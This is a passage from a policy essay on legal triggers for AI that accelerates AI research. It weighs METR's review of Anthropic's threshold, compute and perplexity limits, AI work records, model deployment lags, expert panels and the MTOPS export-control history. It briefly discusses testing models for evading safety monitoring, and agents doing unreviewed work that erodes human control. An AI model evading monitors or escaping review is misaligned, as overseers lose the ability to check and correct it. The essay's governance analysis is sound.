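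Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI, and shared scores with METR for models it had never released. METR found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before it. For example, if the index had been rising by ten points a year, it then rose by 19 points a year.

| Method | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, before adding recent internal models | About 1.7 |
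| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |

The second row comes from Mowshowitz (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by a return to the old pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely. An official who saw only released products would have missed this evidence.

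None of the individual figures reaches 2, although the main interval includes it. If that interval were the only uncertainty, the chance that the true ratio exceeded 2 would be close to 50%. Under the F/(F + M) rule of thumb, that is more than enough to justify a duty to report, but it justifies a pause only if missing a needed pause would do at least about as much harm as pausing needlessly.

But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the shape of the scale. Nobody can directly observe whether the step from 50% to 73% on one benchmark is as large as the next step on a harder one. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

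METR offered two explanations for why the figure was 1.4 when all developers' models were included. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The policy mentions only "aggregate capabilities", so either side in a lawsuit could defend its preferred version of the index.

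### Five answers about different things

Anthropic made further statements about the threshold as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its original filing with the US securities regulator, on 26 October, it said it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. It then amended the filing twice, and Zinner compares the versions.

| Date | Who judged | Judgement | What it concerned |
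|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic, first amended filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold | The company's near future |
| 5 November | METR, review | Plausibly crossed | Models as of 15 July |
| 6 November | Ajeya Cotra | Already crossed | Progress up to October |
| 9 November | Anthropic, system card | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" | One model, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic, second amended filing | Met | Expected future models and the overall pace |

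**The date** explains much of the spread. A company can be below the threshold on 15 July and above it by November. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" widens the difference further, because Anthropic may count acceleration that hasn't happened yet. There is a good reason to allow this, since benchmark scores are "lagging indicators", as Anthropic's filing puts it, and show a faster trend only after the research behind it is over. But an official needs to know how far ahead to look, which neither the policy nor the filing specifies. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

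**The thing judged** also changed. The system card for Mythos 5.2 covered one model, and the filing a day later covered the company's whole research effort, so both can be right. A statute has to specify which of the two it tests. The same choice arises with Alder and Birch, which run the same model but differ in chips and staff.

**The baseline** could change the answer without any new data. METR compared the latest year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up during 2025 had come mostly from causes other than AI, and METR also thinks such causes probably played a large role late that year. Suppose the index rose by ten points a year at first, by 14 after new hires and better planning, and by 19 once AI contributed too. The company is then moving 1.9 times as fast as it did at first. If the middle period lasted three model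 generations, the policy also requires a comparison with 14, which gives a ratio of only 1.4. Brinsa adds that a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it is.

The other half of the baseline, the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, could mean either the old trend continued to today or the pace the company would have today if its AI tools disappeared. Under the second reading, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, other causes account for about 0.2 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the company would then be going about 1.2 times as fast as before, and its actual pace of 1.9 is about 1.6 times that. A lawyer for the government would object that this reading makes the policy's separate causation test nearly redundant, and a lawyer for the company would reply that the text requires both the baseline comparison and the causation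 test.

Attribution produced surprisingly little open disagreement, partly because under the policy a substantial AI contribution need only be plausible. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR's central figures imply that AI alone sped up the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which would not satisfy a law requiring proof that AI alone had doubled it.

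Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, approve the risk reports, and the officer also interprets the policy. METR's judgment of "plausible" therefore had no automatic effect. It was also a weaker finding than "probable", because a claim can be plausible and still probably false. The policy doesn't state how likely a crossing must be before Anthropic determines that one has occurred.

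Cotra (2026) reached a firmer verdict in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra argued that METR had found progress about twice as fast over the past year, that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast, and that the policy requires nothing more. This argument treats "around twice" as double and METR's comparison period as the right baseline, which are reasonable but disputable choices. Anthropic announced the same result four days later, but it relied on expected models and said it was still assessing the data.

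Anthropic made its clearest admission in a document for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. US law makes companies liable for material misstatements and omissions in such filings, which may have encouraged candour. The filing of 2 November had also acknowledged that Anthropic had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

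The determination had no publicly visible deadline. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. On 30 November its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Such a pause doesn't by itself stop a company's researchers from using new models.

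### The evidence behind the redactions

METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of the public version, but it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

Cotra notes that the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are missing. Mowshowitz says the analysis of what might slow progress down is also missing, and Zinner says the same of forecasts of how future models will score. An outsider needs all three to check the threshold, because the policy depends on what caused the acceleration, whether it will continue and what the company expects.

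Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit, because helping competitors speed up would worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. McCandlish wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic also gave METR more access than METR had expected. Full disclosure would not have ended the argument, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together.

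METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study and urged Congress to subpoena the full version. A narrower statutory remedy would give the deciding official everything the reviewer saw, under a duty of secrecy, and let the company redact only the public copy.

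### What a coding test would inherit

A coding test would avoid the two hardest parts of this case. Testers can give the same tasks to engineers and to the AI in the same month, so they don't need a record of how fast a company progressed in 2024. They also don't need to divide credit between AI, new staff and extra chips, because if the AI finishes a task and the logs show no human help, the AI did the work. The score is easy to interpret as a share of tasks, although the choice and weighting of tasks can change the result, just as the choice of scale changes AECI.

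The other problems would remain. Alder could test a model in July, deploy a better one in October and dispute which one the law covered. It could publish "below 90%" when its own estimate was 89.8%. It could expect its next system to pass and still deny that the current one does. A drafter can settle these points in a few sentences by naming the test date, requiring the full estimate and specifying whether forecasts count. Forecasts should probably count for a duty to report if the company relies on them. Restrictions are much easier to defend when they are based on a measured result.

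A coding test can't measure how much AI speeds up progress, and its results can differ greatly from that speedup. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from chips for experiments. If those matter equally and the supply of chips is unchanged, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much work.

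Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten once the easiest ideas are used up. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Still, both figures suggest that a company's engineers and researchers could work ten times faster while its models improved only twice as fast.

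The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If researchers' work accounted for a third of the effect instead of half, tripling the rate would take 27 times as much work. An agency that set a coding threshold to catch a doubling of progress would have to choose a figure for that share and defend it in court, which is one reason to consider measuring acceleration directly.

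## Would a different trigger be easier to administer?

Measured acceleration depends on a disputed baseline, and a coding test needs an expensive task suite, so a legislature might prefer a trigger that an official can count or look up. Candidates include the computing power used to build a model, how well the model predicts text, how much of a company's work AI does, and the age of the models its researchers use. A drafter needs to know whether an official can measure each one, whether a company can game it, whether it tracks the danger of runaway AI research, and whether it gives warning in time.

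### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these to measure. An official multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and the running time, and can check the answer against purchase records and electricity bills. Compute also gives the earliest warning, because a company plans the size of a training run before starting it. The EU's two-week notification deadline can therefore begin when a company learns that it will reach the threshold.

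The weakness of a compute trigger is that compute doesn't reliably track ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. These models fall below California's threshold. The figure includes training after the first stage, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for larger models, so Anthropic may still be covered.

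Better algorithms cause much of this. If they triple the productivity of each operation every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. California would have to cut its threshold almost to the EU's level to keep covering models of the same ability. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will probably be well behind the frontier.

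A drafter could set the compute threshold much lower. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a treaty proposed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare those above 10²². The ban starts at a hundredth of California's figure, a margin that threefold progress a year would use up in about four years. But it would also forbid much training unrelated to automated research.

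Training compute also leaves out inference, the running of finished models. The 50,000-chip cluster that could reach California's threshold in 46 days would perform nearly 8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If Alder used all those operations to run coding agents, none would count towards a training threshold. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of a shift towards inference depend on whether companies use the extra inference to serve customers or to help train new models. Alder could, for example, have its agents write and check millions of practice problems for the next model. A statute would have to specify whether that counts as training.

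A company can't easily hide a large training run, but it can stop the run just below a compute threshold and use its remaining chips for other work. A compute threshold therefore seems more useful for deciding which companies must take a coding test than for replacing the test.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use *perplexity*, a measure of what a model has learned, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. A developer starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

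Suppose that a passage continues with three tokens, and that a model had given them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining *loss*, is the average of the negative logarithms:

−(ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.1) / 3 ≈ 1.07

The perplexity is e^1.07, or about 2.9, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the third token a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of 0.84 and a perplexity of 2.3.

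*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and not cross each one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar call eight days later.

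A company can easily calculate its own perplexity, but comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. For example, a word might add 1.2 to the total loss of both Alder's model and Birch's. If Alder treats the word as one token and Birch splits it into two, Alder averages 1.2 per token and Birch 0.6. Only Birch falls below a limit of 0.7, although both models predicted the word equally well. An official could avoid this by measuring both models' loss per character on the same secret text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily.

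Kaplan's main objection is harder to address. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing working code. This can greatly improve the model while hardly changing its loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with ability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

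| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most. This is a particular problem for a coding law, because models learn much of their programming skill during reinforcement learning.

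Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, and that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company could accumulate unused discoveries and exploit them all at once if it broke the limit or a regulator relaxed it. As an example of gaming, they describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, since it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might also worsen its score through a change made for honest reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

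Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, if a reasonable third party applies it, because it would slow progress and could lead to better rules. But perplexity has a mixed record as a warning sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An official who watched only perplexity would have missed most of the progress in that time. Since then the scores have improved quickly, and a developer learns a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins. A low loss would therefore be a reasonable early trigger for a report, but a high one shouldn't exempt a company from testing.

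Kaplan would replace the single limit with an index of ability after full training, tests of how well a model evades safety monitoring, and an estimate of AI's contribution to the speed of research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. This would cover much more of the danger, but estimating AI's contribution would revive the dispute between METR and Anthropic.

### Records of who does the work

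An official could instead look at how a company works. In a March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, how companies divide their compute, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. These records describe real work, which a test can only sample, and a company produces many of them anyway.

The most quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That doesn't mean Anthropic could do without 90% of its engineers, or even 10%. Suppose Alder's engineers write a million lines of code a month, then start using agents that add 19 million lines while the engineers write as much as before. AI now writes 95% of the code, but it hasn't replaced anyone. The engineers may also be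 deciding what the agents build, rejecting bad work and repairing the training cluster, which a count of lines doesn't measure. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, have produced nearly all such instructions for decades without making programmers unnecessary.

Another of Anthropic's figures shows how large the difference can be. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an official would want to check a sample, but leading a piece of work is much closer to replacing an engineer than typing the code is.

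A law based on the share of code written by AI would also be easy to game. An engineer could lightly rewrite a file so that it counted as human work. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for new code at Google, which is comparable with Anthropic's 90% only if both companies count accepted suggestions, rewritten functions and deleted lines in the same way.

The share of work that no human reviews is a better measure of one danger, that a company loses control of its research because nobody understands what its agents are doing. But a review is hard to define. If an engineer approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day, the company's records would show that a human had reviewed all of them, even though each got an average of 72 seconds. An official could set a minimum review time for each change, or plant a few errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

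Staffing and spending are easier to verify, but they can change for other reasons. A company might lay off engineers because it is short of money, or hire more because AI has made each one more valuable. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking capital's share of research spending. If Alder spends $500 million on researchers and $1.5 billion on research compute, capital's share is 75%. If the price of compute doubles and Alder buys the same amount, the share rises to 86% without any further automation.

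Chan and colleagues conclude that companies should use several measures together because no single one is enough. For example, a rise in AI's role in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if reviewers were also finding more defects in its work. This approach would help an official decide whether to investigate, but it would be harder to turn into an automatic trigger, since the statute would have to specify what happens when the measures disagree. Work records seem best suited to regular reports, which could reveal a change within a month or two and give the official a baseline for judging later claims.

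### The choice no company has to make

The forecasters' test for an automated coder is whether a company would rather give up its software engineers than its AI. A regulator wouldn't need a task suite, comparator or pass rate to apply this test, but would have to rely on the company's word, because no company actually faces that choice. A company that wanted to avoid restrictions would say it couldn't manage without its engineers.

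Real layoffs wouldn't reliably show whether Alder still needs its engineers. It might keep engineers it no longer needs because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, or it might dismiss them and then find that it still needed them. An outage of its coding agents would give some idea of how much the engineers can do without AI, and a public holiday would give some idea of how much the agents can do without engineers. Neither lasts long enough to show what would happen when a cluster failed or a project needed a new plan.

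Even a truthful answer could mislead a legislature that expected this test to identify companies that no longer need engineers. Suppose Alder's engineers and AI together produce 100 units of software a month, while the AI alone would produce 25 and the engineers alone 20. Alder would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an automated coder, but losing the engineers would still cut its output by three-quarters.

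### Rules that avoid a verdict on coding

The AI Futures Project has proposed several rules that an official could apply without deciding how well a system codes. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use an AI system for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they double 2.5 times in nine months. When the best system had a time horizon of 27 hours, the newest one allowed for AI research would have one of about five hours.

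This rule partly adjusts to the pace of progress. When progress is slow, the company loses little because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, but as progress speeds up, the gap widens and the rule slows the company more. Lifland and colleagues add that the public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, which reverses the usual order and gives outsiders time to find problems.

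The official has to know when training ended, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that this would be hard to define. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) offers a solution for a shorter wait. The company would file a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact model, with an auditor, and the waiting period would start that day. Any later change to the model would produce a different hash, so the auditor could tell whether the company was using the same version. The company could keep training the model during the wait, but each new version would need its own wait.

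Short waits might not achieve much. Anthropic has committed to 14 days, and its chief executive has proposed 60 to 90 for the industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both ideas in the AI Futures Project's model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were no longer than this because researchers kept using a slightly older AI system. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but this explanation seems sound.

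Lifland and colleagues' other main option would divide up a company's chips. At least 70% of its compute would have to serve outside customers and 25% would go to safety research, leaving 5% for improving AI. If Alder had a million chips, it could use 50,000 to improve AI. The 30,000 coding agents from the earlier example would take up 30,000 of those, leaving only 20,000 for experiments and training.

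Auditors with access to the company would check the shares. To avoid arguing over what counts as safety research, they would mainly check that the company had published its code and results, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to disguise work on better AI as safety research if its rivals could read it. The customer share is probably easier to manipulate. Alder could sell computing time to a friendly firm that did research on its behalf, so a statute would need rules on affiliates like those in tax law.

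elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think limits on research compute are about as good as delays, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a compute limit slows progress at once and a delay matters more later. Both rules still require auditors to classify what a company's AI is doing. An agent that speeds up software for customers may also be speeding up the next training run.

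These rules also leave open when to start. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive limits would be right at roughly the automated coder milestone, but they disagree among themselves about whether to start sooner. A statute that followed their advice literally would still need someone to decide whether AI had reached that milestone. They recognise that more dangerous milestones may have passed by the time everyone agrees on this one. A legislature could avoid this by applying a mild version of the rules from a fixed date. Lifland and colleagues recommend trying out a safety share of 5–20% now.

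They also believe the US government could impose limits immediately. Another reader objected that no existing federal statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. A third replied that Congress can pass emergency bills within days. The objection about existing powers seems right, since courts expect clear authority for a measure this large. But a statute that set the percentages and dates would need much less rule-making than one that left them to an agency.

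The table compares these options with the coding test.

| Trigger or rule | Can an official measure it? | How could a company game it? | Does it track the danger? | Does it warn in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test | Yes, at high cost | Submit a weakened system | Well for coding, less well for research speed | Yes, if testing precedes internal use |
| Training compute | Yes, from records | Stay just below the line | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, before training starts |
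| Perplexity | Yes, on a shared text | Worsen predictions without losing ability | Misses reinforcement learning | Sometimes |
| Share of code by AI | Yes, with a counting rule | Have people rewrite AI's code | Loosely | Early, but vaguely |
| Work without human review | Partly | Approve changes without reading them | Well for loss of control | As the change happens |
| Preference between AI and engineers | No | Give a convenient answer | Loosely | No |
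| Nine-month-old models | Yes, if companies file hashes | Label research as something else | Slows research more when progress is fast | Needs no warning if already in force |
| Minimum customer share | Yes, with auditors | Sell to friendly firms | Limits resources, not ability | Needs no warning if already in force |

### A panel or an official

A law could also leave the milestone loosely defined and appoint someone to decide when it has been reached. Companies often do this in contracts through *expert determination*, in which a specialist decides a technical question, such as the value of a business, and courts rarely reopen the decision.

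OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a version of this in October 2025, agreeing that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies didn't explain in their announcement who would choose the panel or what test it would use. OpenAI's charter describes such AI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which is at least as hard to apply as "any coding task".

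The arrangement lost much of its importance within months. Under revised terms the companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so a verdict no longer determines how long they last. Both companies had excellent lawyers and strong reasons to want a workable definition, but they apparently found a date easier to use.

A panel works in a contract partly because both sides have agreed to accept its answer. A company facing a government order hasn't agreed to this, and it can demand reasons and an appeal. When experts disagree, the result can also depend on how their views are combined. Another proposal from Lifland and colleagues would have outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's operations, with a limit of, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. If three equally weighted assessors put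 Alder's risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is about 1.2%, so Alder is over the limit even though two of the three think it is safely below. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if done well, but they concede that it depends on accurate assessors and that companies would put pressure on those assessors.

The alternative is for a named official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, to make the finding after a hearing. The official would consider the coding score, the work records and the company's evidence, and publish reasons that a court could review. A panel could still advise. The official would be more exposed to political pressure than independent experts, but voters and Congress would know whom to hold responsible.

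Hearings are slow, however. At the current pace, the best systems' time horizons would grow by nearly 80% during a 90-day hearing. US drug law deals with a similar problem. The government must normally offer a manufacturer a hearing before withdrawing a drug's approval, but if the Secretary of Health finds an "imminent hazard", the Secretary can suspend approval first and offer a fast hearing afterwards. Only the Secretary or an acting Secretary can use this power. In 1977 the Secretary used it to stop general sales of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The ordinary procedure didn't end until November 1978.

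A coding law could use the same sequence. The official could require reports and testing immediately, then hold a hearing before imposing restrictions, unless the evidence showed an imminent hazard. An emergency order should expire after a short period, perhaps 30 days, unless the official has begun the hearing by then.

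## How could the test be revised as models improve?

Writing a technical rule usually takes much longer than a 90-day hearing. An American agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments, answer the important ones and publish a final version, which can easily take 18 months. Kinniment and colleagues measured AI time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon of the best public models would double five times in 18 months, growing 32-fold from 27 hours to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If the rule set its restriction line at 40 hours, those models would cross the line about 16 months before the rule took effect.

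This assumes the trend holds. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the change would be about sixfold. The measured rate has held up in most checks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger engineers on its harder tasks. If it had, the times for those tasks would be too short, and AI would be improving even faster than the trend suggests.

The test compares AI with an experienced engineer to detect when models pass that threshold, so the threshold doesn't have to change when they do. The tasks do need replacing, because models learn the published ones and the best systems eventually solve nearly all of them. The human baseline can also change. Engineers who have worked with AI for years may be slower without it, so a newly recruited group could make an unchanged system look faster. The agency could check for this by having each new group repeat some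 of the old tasks.

### Statute, rule and annex

A legislature can let the agency replace tasks quickly without letting it rewrite the whole law by dividing the test into three layers.

| Layer | Contents | Who changes it | Plausible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Purpose, companies covered, duty to report, power to restrict | Congress | Years |
| Agency rule | Pass marks, human comparator, formulas, method of choosing tasks | Agency, after full public comment | 12–18 months |
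| Technical annex | Current task suite, standard scaffold, scoring code | Agency, by published order | One to three months |

The annex carries a legal risk in the United States because a court could treat a new suite that changes which systems a company must report as a rule that needed the full procedure. Congress can prevent this by expressly providing a shorter procedure, such as 30 days for comments on the method and the sample tasks. It could also limit the shorter procedure to changes that leave the line about as hard to cross, and require the full procedure for all others.

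The statute's purpose clause limits what the agency can do with either procedure. Weil and colleagues suggest wording that confines updates to the most advanced models, or to models that substantially increase a named risk. For a coding trigger, the clause could direct the agency to identify systems that can do, unaided, most of an experienced frontier engineer's work. The agency could then replace an outdated test suite but not extend the law to a chatbot that helps students with homework.

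Legislators sometimes make little provision for updates. Weil and colleagues note that SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment. Its successor, SB 53, requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to enact them.

A formula written into the statute would avoid both the delay and the discretion. If a law used a training compute threshold to decide which companies must take the coding test, it could cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to allow for better algorithms. Companies would know every threshold in advance. But any error in the assumed rate of improvement would compound. If algorithms became only twice as efficient each year, the threshold after three years would be 27 times lower when it should have been eight times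 lower, and the law would cover many companies unnecessarily.

### Borrowing someone else's test

An agency can make an outside document binding by naming it in a regulation, which is called *incorporation by reference*. In the US, the Office of the Federal Register has to approve this, and its approval covers only a specific edition. A later edition has no legal force until the agency amends the regulation, so old editions can stay in force for a long time. The federal workplace safety agency adopted many industry standards in 1971 and was still replacing references to outdated editions decades later.

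Naming a specific edition in the law lets the public comment on the test that will apply, and it prevents a private organisation from changing the law by publishing an update. A new version of a coding test can change the gap between models, as FrontierCode 2.0 did. If the law automatically followed the latest version, a test publisher that sells coding AI, as Cognition does, could use an update to change which of its competitors the law covered.

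Congress has sometimes let a private organisation update a legal standard. Under US drug law, regulators judge the strength and purity of many medicines against the current edition of the United States Pharmacopeia, a private organisation's handbook. A law on the superhuman coder milestone could work similarly if the organisation updating the test sold no AI and a public official could reject its changes. However, material that an agency incorporates into its rules by reference has to be reasonably available to the people it affects, so the agency could incorporate the method for choosing and marking tasks but not the secret tasks themselves.

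An outside standard may also arrive late. The EU's AI Act relies on European standards bodies to write the technical details of its requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The EU postponed some of the law's deadlines partly because of this delay. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the category that would include a superhuman coder.

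### How "supercomputers" outgrew their definition

The United States has regulated another fast-moving technology with a single number. To keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes, it required exporters to get a licence for machines above a certain speed, measured in *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the changes to this limit. From 1996, the figures below are for a group of countries that included China and Russia.

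| Set or announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for others |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for others |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | New unit, weighted teraflops |

The licensing threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, though the early figures applied to a wider group of countries. Without these increases, the government would have been licensing ordinary office computers. A typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which is 30 to 60 times the 1992 definition of a high-performance computer. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of these chips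 would reach about 190,000 MTOPS.

Congress wanted some control over these increases. A November 1997 law required the executive branch to justify proposed changes in a report, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The report had to cover whether foreign suppliers already sold such machines, their military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. The law also required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the more sensitive countries. The President could raise that figure, but only six months after sending Congress the report.

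With a six-month waiting period, the increases could barely keep up with the technology. The wait for the increase announced in July 1999 ended on 1 February 2000, and the administration announced the next one the same day. That one took effect on 14 August, and the administration notified Congress of another on 30 August. In October, Congress shortened a notice period in the law to 60 days. Technology that doubles every year improves by about 40% in six months. At their current pace, AI time horizons would more than triple in that time.

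The reports were also weak, but the increases went ahead anyway. The executive branch defended the July 1999 levels by saying that some computers were "widely available" and therefore impossible to control, but neither law nor regulation defined those terms. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the rise to 190,000. IT World Canada reported that the auditors thought the government had relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the latest report still did not fully address the three required subjects.

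Changing the unit took much longer than changing the number. A study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in late 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor measure for export controls. Buyers could link permitted machines into a cluster that did the work of a forbidden one. Three official or think-tank reviews in 2000 and 2001 recommended dropping the measure. President Clinton supported ending the controls in January 2001 but kept them because the 1997 law required them. In 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. A new unit, based on how fast a computer adds and multiplies long numbers, arrived only in February 2006, two months after an international export-control group approved it.

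The history of MTOPS is a strong argument against naming either a number or a unit in a statute about coding AI, although the measure's defenders had a reasonable case. Everyone could apply it, the government could adjust the figure, and nobody had an obviously better alternative. A law that referred to "a time horizon of 40 hours" would name both a number and a unit. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value.

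A coding law shouldn't copy the reason for the increases, however. Export officials raised the threshold partly because withholding machines that a buyer could get elsewhere was pointless. Once several companies have superhuman coders, they will probably make the same argument for raising the coding threshold. But a system can speed up AI research just as much when a competitor has one too, though the argument would have some merit against a restriction that only helped foreign rivals.

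### A power that the European Commission has barely touched

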